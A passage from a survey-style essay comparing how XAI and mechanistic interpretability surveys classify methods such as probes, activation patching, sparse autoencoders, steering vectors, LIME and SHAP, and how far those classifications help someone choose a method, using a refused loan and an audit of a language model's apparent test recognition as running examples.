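| Scheme | Probes | Activation patching | Sparse autoencoders | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
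| Bereska and Gavves | Concept-based, and mechanistic (observation) | Mechanistic (intervention) | Mechanistic (observation) | Concept-based |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Concept-based | Describing components | Decomposing the network | Describing components |
| Lin and colleagues | Diagnostic tool | Causal intervention | Unsupervised task vectors | Task vectors |
| Barez and colleagues | A separate family in the text, concept-based in the summary table | Circuit analysis | Feature extraction | Representation control |

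The surveys classify activation patching most consistently, probably because its name describes a specific operation. Their disagreement over probes is mainly historical. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that probing long predates mechanistic interpretability and that people now often call it mechanistic because researchers in the field adopted it. The surveys broadly agree on what a probe can and cannot show, so the label matters little to someone deciding whether to train one.

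The disagreement over sparse autoencoders could matter more. Lin and colleagues classify them as a special, unsupervised kind of steering vector (which they call a "task vector") because researchers can add the learned directions to a model's activations. This classification might lead a reader to think that a sparse autoencoder is a ready-made control tool, although Lin and colleagues say that it performs worse than supervised methods for control. Sharkey and colleagues give a better idea of how much work remains after training, because their scheme treats decomposition as only the first of three steps.

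Steering vectors move between categories because people use them both to understand a model and to control it.

### The four tools on the XAI axes

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka apply the XAI axes to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, calling it post-hoc and model-specific. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the wider field, also treats it as one class of XAI methods. Kadem and Zheng instead make it a third branch, separate from inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation.

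This is another disagreement about words. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "post-hoc" for anything researchers do after training. Kadem and Zheng also define post-hoc methods as methods for trained models, but they mean explanations of individual predictions that leave the mechanism unexplained. Their preferred method, switching off parts of a trained network and measuring what changes, is post-hoc in the ordinary sense.

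In the usual sense of the terms, all four tools are post-hoc because they work on trained models, so the ante-hoc/post-hoc distinction doesn't separate them from one another. It would still separate them from efforts to train networks that are easier to analyze, which Bereska and Gavves list as acting before or during training.

The model-agnostic axis also fails to distinguish the four tools, because all of them need access to activations and so count as "model-specific". They differ, however, in how easily they transfer between kinds of network. Probes can work on many kinds, and researchers have trained them on language models, image models and game-playing systems. Sparse autoencoders are harder to transfer. Sharkey and colleagues say it is not obvious how to apply them to representations spread across several attention heads, the components that move information between positions in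 a text. A taxonomy could show this difference by using one axis for access to internals and another for the kinds of network a method suits.

The local/global axis separates methods slightly better. Bereska and Gavves classify activation patching as local, and probes and sparse autoencoders as both local and global, though they call these general tendencies. A steering vector is also hard to place, because researchers can derive it from many prompts and then use it to change a single answer.

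The axis is still useful for assessing a particular result. Researchers often find a circuit by averaging over many examples of a task. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that such a circuit can closely match the network's average performance but poorly approximate its behaviour on individual examples. An audit team trying to explain one suspicious answer could be misled by a circuit that was accurate on average.

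Speith's two additional axes, functioning and result, are more useful. On the functioning axis, activation patching and steering count as perturbation if the category includes changes to activations as well as to inputs. Probes and sparse autoencoders do not perturb anything, so this axis reproduces the division between causal and correlational methods. The result axis could separate all four methods, but it would need new categories, because none of their results fits comfortably under feature relevance, examples or surrogate models. Activation patching scores each component, much as feature attribution scores inputs. A probe's result is a classifier, a sparse autoencoder's is a dictionary of directions, and a steering vector's is a change in behaviour.

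### LIME and SHAP on the mechanistic axes

Conversely, surveys of mechanistic interpretability nearly always group LIME and SHAP together, although XAI surveys find many differences between them. Barez and colleagues place both under input attribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents both as model-agnostic, post-hoc methods and contrasts them with methods that explain a model's internal mechanisms.

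Surveys disagree, however, on where LIME and SHAP belong. Bereska and Gavves cite LIME and Shapley values, the mathematical idea behind SHAP, under behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box. They put gradient-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients, in a separate attributional category. Barez and colleagues put all three methods in one category and reserve "behavioural" for tests of a model's outputs. The first scheme groups methods by the access they need, and the second by the kind of answer they give. A bank that can only query a supplier's model would find the first more useful.

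On the causal axis, LIME belongs with activation patching. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define intervention-based approaches as those that alter the network or its inputs, and LIME alters the input. Sharkey and colleagues also describe attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, as attempts to measure causal importance, though writers on mechanistic interpretability often describe input attribution as correlational. LIME does not show the steps between input and output. The causal axis would be clearer if it specified what the researcher intervenes on.

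The other mechanistic axes barely apply to LIME and SHAP, which are neither bottom-up nor top-down because they neither start from the network's components nor search inside the network for a human concept. They can still help with reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues include them among the methods for finding what makes a component activate, since a researcher can treat the activation of one neuron as the output to explain. The researcher could then use LIME to estimate which words in a prompt increase that neuron's activation.

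### Attribution as one problem

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), is the most developed attempt to join the two traditions. They argue that three lines of research share one problem, which is how to score the contributions of different things to a model's output. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores parts of the network.

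The Shapley value shows how literally the methods correspond. For a set $N$ of $n$ contributors, the score of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the result with only the contributors in $S$, and the formula averages how much $i$ adds to every possible group. In SHAP, the contributors are input features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. In Data Shapley, the contributors are training examples, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on $S$. In Neuron Shapley, the contributors are neurons, and $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working.

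Zhang and colleagues find similar counterparts for other techniques. These are some of their examples.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Network components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change or removal | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
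| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how the prediction changes. Leave-one-out retraining removes one training example and trains the model again. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Datamodels and COAR fit a linear model, as LIME does, to predict the effect of removing training examples (datamodels) or network components (COAR).

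The technique axis helps people predict a method's trade-offs from those of similar methods. Gradient methods often approximate the effects of direct changes with less computation. Influence functions avoid retraining, and attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass instead of a separate run for every component. These approximations are less accurate, however. Attribution patching, for example, assumes that a small change predicts the effect of a large one. Someone who knows how such approximations work for training data can expect a similar trade-off for network components.

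The inference does not hold for comparisons between columns, because two methods that share a technique can require very different amounts of computation. Removing an input feature takes one more run of the model, while removing a training example directly means retraining the model.

The framework also specifies how LIME and SHAP differ. Zhang and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that eight feature-attribution methods all fit a linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the fit. LIME and the most common version of SHAP both switch features on and off and minimise squared error, but they weight the altered inputs differently. Plain gradients belong to the same family, as the limiting case in which the changes to the input shrink towards zero. This supports Samek and Müller's decision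 to group gradients with perturbations, though it also shows why other authors can reasonably separate them.

What a method assigns scores to still matters more to most users than the technique it uses. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which feature attribution might not show that a model relies on a sensitive feature, while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. A bank that used only SHAP could miss the problem. Their scheme also has an obvious place for influence functions, unlike the basic XAI axes.

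However, of the four mechanistic tools, only activation patching is clearly an attribution method. Zhang and colleagues treat steering as an application that attribution can improve. They say that sparse autoencoders are not strictly attribution methods because they learn new components instead of scoring existing ones, although researchers can score the new components afterwards. An ordinary probe doesn't fit either, since it doesn't score how much something contributes to the output.

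Bereska and Gavves describe another candidate for a common framework, causal abstraction, which covers both LIME and circuit-based explanations. It treats the network and its explanation as two causal models and checks whether an intervention on one has the matching effect in the other. This could apply to any explanation that predicts the effects of interventions, including one built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. But researchers need a specific causal hypothesis to run the check, and a probe's score or a list of learned features does not provide one.

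## Why are there so many taxonomies?

Researchers have published hundreds of XAI surveys, and many come with their own taxonomy. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed over 70 surveys published up to early 2021, most of them from 2019 or later. The largest count is in *XAIR* (2023), a review of reviews for software developers. Its search of several databases for XAI reviews from 2018 to 2022 returned 1,327 results, of which 227 remained after checks for relevance, duplicates and quality. Not all of these are taxonomies. About 44% cover explanation methods in general or the theory of explanation, and the rest cover narrower subjects, such as particular applications or types of data.

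Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. The nearest is *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), which collected 30 comprehensive surveys published since 2022. It left out preprints and, except for very recent work, anything with fewer than 10 citations, so the true total is probably much higher.

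Some surveys are also very widely read. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, lists 17 from 2015 to 2021 with more than 1,000 citations each and remarks that this may be enough to warrant a survey of surveys, before proposing his own classification.

### A young field that should settle down

In 2022, Speith blamed most of the inconsistencies on the field's youth. Interest in XAI had revived only recently, and the field had grown so fast that uniformity was hardly possible. If youth were the main cause, the taxonomies should have become more alike since then, though Speith did not predict this. *XAIR* gave some reason to expect convergence. By 2022 reviews were shifting from general overviews to specific methods and applications, which it took as a sign that the need for generic reviews had been met.

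Researchers kept publishing new general schemes anyway. Karimi's, from March 2026, sorts methods by whether they explain the data, the model or a decision. Zhong published the five roles of GFGE in October, and Barez and colleagues published their survey of mechanistic interpretability in November. *Mechanist*, which has eleven families, appeared in between, as did narrower schemes such as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of one kind of explanation.

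The new schemes have not settled the old disputes either. Karimi's decision category is for explanations of specific outputs, but he puts LIME and SHAP, which explain single predictions, in the model category. He puts TCAV in the decision category, although its inventors call it global.

Researchers have agreed more about the basic axes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for models that analyse tissue images, uses three axes called stage, type and scope. These are Speith's three common distinctions with one name changed. But most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local, so the agreed axes put most of them in the same category. Speith had already cited another taxonomy for computational pathology in 2022.

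New methods create a real need for new categories. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. The most common topic, at 31% of papers, was concept-based explanation, which includes sparse autoencoders. These became popular in interpretability research only in 2023, so a 2021 survey is unlikely to have had a good category for them.

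This explains why the list of categories keeps growing, but not why authors still disagree about LIME, which dates from 2016. XAI as a whole is not very young either. Karimi notes that as early as the 1980s, researchers recognised the problem of explaining AI and how vaguely they had defined it.

### Separate communities

Some of the confusion comes from groups of researchers who worked on similar problems without reading one another. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell this story for language models, and distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

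- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns inputs into outputs.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

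Suppose the audit team trains a probe to detect test recognition and stops there. The work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but not in the narrow technical sense, because the team has not intervened on anything. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who is on the team.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, were analysing neural language models by 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the separate term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from heat maps for image classifiers. Interpretability in machine learning mostly meant such heat maps at the time, and many researchers distrusted them.

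This distinction made sense in computer vision. But in 2021 Olah's line of research moved to language models, where NLP researchers were already using probes, studying individual neurons and testing their findings with causal interventions. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP and took up this research because they worried that advanced AI posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and those who knew of it complained that it was reinventing their tools.

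The resulting classifications can be odd. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, classified activation patching as mechanistic. He did not classify the paper he credited with the technique as mechanistic, although that paper had used the technique to edit a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Gradient-based feature attribution has become a standard mechanistic tool, even though Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude it.

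Saphra and Wiegreffe's earlier work belongs to the NLP tradition, and they assigned papers to communities by the lead authors' backgrounds and networks. A mechanistic interpretability researcher might tell the history differently. Still, their account explains well why similar work has different names and why "mechanistic" is an unreliable label. It explains much less about why the XAI surveys disagree, even though they often cite the same papers.

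### A concept with no single meaning

A standard taxonomy may be impossible because "interpretability" does not refer to one thing. Zachary Lipton's classic paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), argues that researchers want interpretability for several reasons, apply the word to several properties, and seldom define it. The paper also separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, many later surveys built on this small taxonomy, so Lipton's paper also helped to produce more taxonomies.

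The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the concept of interpretability is unclear. She also argued that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve in other ways. For example, a regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination could compare its refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups without explaining any single refusal. If Krishnan is right, it makes more sense to classify methods by what people want from them than by the kind of interpretability they provide.

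Researchers still have not agreed on the basic terms. Zhong finds three positions in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors think interpretable models can explain their outputs by default. Others think explainable models are interpretable, but not every interpretable model gives valid explanations. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Moshkovitz and colleagues found formal definitions of explainability objectives in only 11% of the papers they analysed.

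Karimi thinks there is a single right answer. He argues that XAI questions are questions about causes, and that the true causal model of a system is both sufficient and necessary for answering them. But he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so it is unsurprising that having this model is sufficient. Even if he is right, the result does not help the bank decide whether an applicant needs a counterfactual or a list of feature weights.

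The vagueness of "interpretability" helps explain why surveys cover different methods, with only some including ante-hoc models or probes. It explains less about disagreements at the lower levels of a taxonomy. The dispute over whether Integrated Gradients uses perturbation, for instance, doesn't depend on what "interpretability" means, and a one-sentence definition of "perturbation" could have prevented it.

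### Nothing removes a bad taxonomy

Researchers seldom test whether a taxonomy works, and Kundisch and colleagues found this even in information systems. Researchers who propose XAI taxonomies tend to justify them by what they cover. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a table showing which topics each earlier survey covers, with a note that the new paper's own row shows its intended scope and is not an independent ranking of quality. The caveat is warranted, because a paper will usually do well in a comparison when its authors choose the topics.

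Contradictions can also go unnoticed because surveys cover different methods. Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys that together mention over 100 algorithms, but about 82% of the algorithms appear in fewer than five surveys. Only a few famous methods, such as LIME and SHAP, appear often enough for anyone to compare how surveys label them.

That publication rewards novelty over testing is harder to show, because the best figures are about methods, not taxonomies. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the papers in their sample proposed new methods, while only 11% included user studies. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of XAI papers include evidence from a human evaluation. The two figures differ partly because the samples differ. If researchers rarely test explanations on people, they probably test classifications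 of explanations even less. The 17 surveys on Karimi's list show that a survey can collect over 1,000 citations whether or not its categories help anyone.

Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast this with deep learning, where researchers also built first and developed theory later. Better models got better scores, so researchers could tell which ideas worked. XAI has no such clear signal of progress, and it is hard to see what could provide one for taxonomies.

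Researchers outside the field might provide some of this pressure, if they use the work that helps them and ignore the rest. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of NLP in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, which included all papers from the two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them. A classifier estimated the research area of papers from outside the two conferences. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and sorted 585 papers by theme.

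Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas of NLP, but papers in those areas also got most of their citations from outside their own area. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine-translation paper from that year. Over 33% of the papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on its most cited work proposed new methods. However, 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Survey respondents mostly thought that NLP would still have progressed without interpretability research, but more slowly.

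This is good evidence that other NLP researchers use findings from interpretability, but not that they use its taxonomies, which Mosbach and colleagues did not study separately. "Outside the field" here means elsewhere in NLP, so we can learn little from the results about banks, regulators or safety auditors. If useful findings can spread without an agreed classification, other researchers have little reason to demand a better one.

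Some researchers want more unity. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from interpretability research, 25% of the answers mentioned a big picture and a unified understanding. But attempts to provide one often produce yet another taxonomy. Speith, Schwalbe and Finzel, Zhong and Karimi all complained about fragmentation, and each proposed a new scheme in response.

### Different questions, different classifications

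The best defence of having many taxonomies comes from explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that different questions about the same thing can call for different explanations. Speith appeals to it in a footnote. He concedes that the discrepancies between taxonomies would be a serious failure if they were meant to strictly describe what exists, but he judges them more leniently and accepts that taxonomies with different aims will differ.

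Having several taxonomies is reasonable up to a point, because people need different things from them. A bank that can only query a supplier's model needs to know what access each method requires, while an applicant the bank turns down cares about what the explanation contains. A single taxonomy would need several axes to serve both well, and one with enough axes for everyone would be too long to use.

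On a pluralist view, most of the conflicting labels for LIME and TCAV are acceptable because the surveys were describing different properties of the same methods. Different meanings of "perturbation" or "mechanistic" are also acceptable, as long as authors say which they mean.

Accepting more than one taxonomy does not justify factual mistakes, such as excluding local and visual explanations from model-specific methods. It also doesn't justify a diagram that presents overlapping categories as alternatives, or a survey that defines a category and then doesn't follow its own definition.

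The defence that taxonomies differ because their purposes differ also works only for authors who say what question their taxonomy is meant to answer. Many builders of information-systems taxonomies never make this clear, and XAI surveys with the same omission cannot easily use the defence.

Nor does pluralism explain why the four mixed surveys disagree with one another, since all of them are broad introductions to XAI.

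## What does each classification axis tell someone choosing a method?

An axis guides choice if knowing where a method falls on it changes which method someone should use for a given goal. It is reasonable to apply this test even to taxonomies designed for teaching, because people also use them to choose methods. For example, *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses Speith's taxonomy to guide the choice of methods for a clinical decision-support system under the EU's AI Act.

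An axis could show any of three separate things: whether someone can run a method, what question the method answers, or whether the answer is good enough to act on. For example, a bank may want to know which features counted most in one decision by a supplier's model. It may be able to run LIME on the model and get a list of those features, but still not know whether the list is accurate.

### Stage, and the case for simple models

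The choice between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation matters most before the model exists. The first question in Speith's proposed decision tree for choosing methods could be whether the system already exists. If it does and nobody can replace it, only post-hoc methods remain, and this axis cannot help someone choose among them.

If the choice is still open, a well-known argument favors ante-hoc models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects mainly that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. An explanation that perfectly matched a black-box model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, so one that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

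Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in the US justice system to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in this data, so the linear model could have depended on race even if COMPAS never used it.

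Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict power grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the researchers gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She says she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, though she admits that good simple models can take a lot of computation and expertise to build.

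Critics doubt that this works everywhere. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reply that ante-hoc models can lose predictive power, that some systems cannot be built this way, and that only people with some expertise can read them. The point about expertise seems overstated for a list of three rules. Speith, a co-author, argues elsewhere that unfaithfulness is mostly a problem for model-agnostic methods, though he accepts that some high-stakes cases may still require ante-hoc models. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) defends simpler models fitted to a black box as the best available way to understand it, but leaves the problem that worries Rudin, a poor fit between the two, for the field to solve.

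Rudin's argument also assumes that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. This describes LIME well, but not counterfactuals or activation patching. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application. Rudin separately objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change may differ from one person to another.

For a bank that is commissioning a new credit model, I think the balance favours

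Loan applications are structured data, and the bank can train a small decision tree alongside a complex model and compare their accuracy. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Neither proposal helps the audit team, because its language model already exists and no small decision tree could replace it.

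### Access and cost

In practice, model access rules out more methods than any other basic axis, because someone who can only submit inputs can't use a method that needs gradients. But the label "model-specific" covers several kinds of access. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, activation patching needs the ability to overwrite activations, and influence functions also need the training data. A supplier could provide some of these without the others.

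Access is weaker evidence of quality, because using a model's internals does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test of methods that use gradients to draw heat maps. Researchers compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or had been trained on randomly labelled data. Only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything useful. Later work found that the result depends partly on the task and the network, so a method that fails on one task may pass on another.

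The computing resources a method needs can also decide whether someone can run it. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that LIME and the model-agnostic version of SHAP often need hundreds of queries to the model. Gradient methods need less computation, while mechanistic methods may need dedicated infrastructure. A bank can wait a few minutes before it writes a refusal letter, but a system that must flag suspicious network traffic immediately cannot. Methods are hard to place on this axis because the resources they need depend on the model, the size of the input and the number of explanations. Dhar and colleagues leave computing resources out of their table of methods for this reason.

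### Scope and the people who need explanations

Scope is whether a method explains one decision (local) or the model's general behavior (global). Langer and colleagues conjecture that it can also be used to match methods to people. Those affected by a decision will probably care about fairness to individuals and so may need local explanations, while regulators may care about fairness more generally and need global ones.

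*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a guide to complying with transparency rules, also matches local explanations to affected individuals and global ones to policymakers and compliance officers. It adds that an auditor may want both. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) says that the right scope also depends on the goal. Developers may want local explanations when they investigate an unusual case and global ones when they try to improve part of a model.

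Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly by comparing how well affected people and regulators judge fairness with each kind of explanation. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications claiming that XAI helps satisfy people's goals, but most offered no empirical evidence. Where a publication did not say who had a goal, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group, mostly by common sense.

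Related studies have mixed results. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations of a refused loan found local explanations clearer and more intuitive than global ones. This fits the conjecture, but the participants were not loan applicants. In a healthcare study, *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), a group of 11 participants strongly preferred local explanations, while groups of 22 and 16 rated global explanations as more understandable. The group of 22 had the weakest preferences. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) found no difference between local and global explanations in helping users understand how a recommender system could improve, but users did better with both than with either alone.

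The groups are also less distinct than the conjecture requires. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. The interviews also showed a need for both local and global explanations.

Someone choosing a method can use scope to rule out those that don't fit their question, but there is little evidence for a rule such as "give applicants local explanations". Scope can also rule out methods that would work, since researchers can often combine many local explanations to describe the whole model.

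### Functioning, result and output format

Functioning adds little to what a user learns from access and cost, but it can reveal a likely weakness. For example, a method that deletes someone's income from a loan application may be testing the model on an application unlike any in its training data. That is a reason to check the explanation, but it doesn't show that a different method would do better.

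The form of the result matters much more, because it determines what question someone can use the explanation to answer. Feature attribution, for example, is a poor guide to what an applicant should change. Suppose a credit score depends only on how many credit cards someone has. It rises from 0 with no cards to 20 with two, then falls to 10 with four and keeps falling. For an applicant with four cards, relative to a reference applicant with none, both SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the number of cards an attribution of +10. Yet a fifth card would lower the applicant's credit score, and cancelling one would raise it.

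This problem is general. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both produce scores that add up to the change in output, and both are linear, meaning that the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. Chaszczewicz cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that users of any method with these two properties cannot generally do better than random guessing at certain tasks, including finding a change that would alter a decision. The proof does not rule out success on simple models, such as linear ones with independent features.

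The result axis can therefore only help the refused applicant if it separates counterfactuals from feature attribution, which Speith's combined taxonomy does not do.

Output format is mostly a decision to make after choosing a method. Dhar and colleagues point out that SHAP values can become a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary. Similarly, a bank that wants a written explanation can turn the results of LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search into sentences, so this requirement doesn't help it choose among them. The format still matters to the reader, though. Speith suggests that text may be unsuitable when someone has to decide quickly, because it takes time to read.

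### Causes and labels

The causal axis identifies which question a method answers, and the audit team needs this information more than the bank does. The causal label alone isn't enough to choose a method, though. LIME counts as causal because it changes the input, but it can only show that a phrase in the prompt affects the answer, not that the model recognised a test.

Whether a method is supervised partly determines whether someone can run it, because the audit team cannot train a probe until it has labelled prompts as tests or ordinary use. The axis does not indicate whether the labels are good. If all the test prompts are longer than the ordinary ones, the probe may learn to detect length instead of tests.

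### Filtering the eleven methods

The two cases show how far these axes can narrow the choice. Suppose the bank can only query a supplier's model and the applicant wants to know what to change. The auditors have full access to their model and its training data. The table counts how many of the eleven methods remain after each constraint in each case.

| Constraint | Refused loan | Suspicious test result |
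|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| The model already exists | 10 | 10 |
| The method works with the available access | 3 | 10 |
| The result is of the right kind | 1 | 5 |
| The method gives causal evidence | 1 | 3 |

In the loan case, the first constraint rules out only the decision tree. The access constraint then rules out seven more methods, leaving LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, so the basic axes cannot separate them. Choosing by the form of the result leaves only counterfactuals.

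If the applicant wanted to know what had counted against the application, LIME and SHAP would remain instead. The difference in how they work does not show which is more accurate for this model, and the two may disagree about the same decision. Even when only counterfactuals remain, the bank has to choose which ones to offer, and none of the axes distinguishes changes that are realistic for this applicant, such as paying off a small debt, from those that would take years, such as building a longer employment history.

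In the audit, requiring evidence about a concept inside the model removes LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations, which are about inputs, and influence functions, which are about training examples. Requiring causal evidence then removes probes and sparse autoencoders from the remaining five methods. TCAV is borderline because it calculates the effect of a small change to the activations without making the change.

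A team cannot choose between TCAV, activation patching and steering vectors from the axes alone, because the choice depends partly on what the team has already found. Steering makes sense if the team has a candidate direction for "this is a test", while patching can help find where in the network the relevant information is. The axes also don't show whether a result is convincing. If adding the "test" direction changes the model's behaviour, the team should check whether adding a random vector of the same size does too.

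Filtering can also remove methods that the team needs. Bereska and Gavves classify activation patching as local, so a team that wants a general conclusion might reject it, even though the team could repeat the experiment on hundreds of prompts. The causal constraint removes probes, but training a probe is one way to find a direction for steering. Filtering treats methods as alternatives, but an investigation may need several in sequence.

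### The missing link to tasks

Chaszczewicz argues that XAI in general lacks a link between methods and tasks. Surveys mostly sort methods into technical categories, such as gradient or attention methods, and seldom by what they are good for, such as debugging, decision-making or finding spurious correlations. One survey of XAI in healthcare, which also used technical categories, concluded that there was still no definite answer as to which method to choose.

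Her evidence comes from the histories of heat maps for images, attention weights for text, and methods for explaining networks that process graphs, such as molecules. In each case, researchers first presented a method with simple demonstrations. Others then found flaws in it, and later evaluations gave conflicting results.

Attention weights, for instance, control how much a language model draws on each part of its input, and many researchers read them as measures of importance. One team found that very different weights often led to almost the same output, which suggested that the weights did not explain it. A second team disputed the tests. A third pointed out that the critics had studied only one type of language task, and claimed that attention explained more in others. A user can't learn from the category "attention methods" which tasks attention explains better.

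The three histories were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Some surveys do discuss uses, but even McDermid and colleagues' table of people and purposes does not provide the tested link that Chaszczewicz wants.

One of her own examples suggests that adding a task axis might not be enough. Researchers built a decision tree that recommends methods for graph networks based on the type of explanation and the measure of success the user cares about. When they tried it on a new dataset, the best method was one the tree never recommends. Another study found that the best method varied by dataset and also depended strongly on the network's design. A task category can guide choice only if methods that did well on a task keep doing well on new data and new models.

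### Axes chosen for their consequences

Dhar and colleagues try to make a taxonomy more practical by choosing axes based on their real-world implications. Their framework covers who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. They distinguish four groups: developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions, such as patients. They classify methods by scope, model access, cost and focus. Focus separates behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic ones.

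This works fairly well for the refused loan. Dhar and colleagues match counterfactuals to subjects, operators and validators, and match LIME and SHAP to developers and validators. The applicant, as a subject, would therefore get a counterfactual, as in the filtering above.

The framework works less well for the audit. It recommends probes for validators but assigns sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing to developers. Auditors who followed this could learn that the model represents test recognition without learning whether that representation affects its behaviour. The framework has no causal axis that would make this gap visible. Dhar and colleagues say that validators may need mechanistic methods too, and they describe their matches as starting points, not firm recommendations.

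Users also need some information that falls outside any classification of methods for explaining a model's predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) covers the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model in addition to predictions, and lists 112 questions that users might ask. For example, a user may need to know whether the data sources are reliable in all conditions, a question that neither SHAP nor a counterfactual can answer.

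Dhar and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined hospital model that predicts whether patients with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The clinician needs an explanation that supports action, and the hospital has little money for explanation tools. Dhar and colleagues therefore decide that the explanation should be local, cheap and based on feature attribution, and choose SHAP. The clinician would see a ranked bar chart in which a recent emergency admission adds 0.24 to the predicted risk and low sodium adds 0.18.

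This choice does not follow from their classification. They match SHAP to developers and validators, not to operators such as clinicians, and their discussion of scope lists it as a global method. Most of the narrowing came from deciding to use feature attribution, which the four axes do not require. Counterfactuals are also local and behavioural, and the framework matches them to operators. SHAP may not support action either, for the same reason it could mislead the applicant with four credit cards. A score of +0.18 for low sodium does not show that raising the patient's sodium would lower the predicted risk, let alone the actual risk of readmission.

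## Do methods in the same category give the same answer?

Two explanation methods can fall in the same category on every basic axis and still rank the same features in opposite orders, even for a model simple enough to work through by hand.

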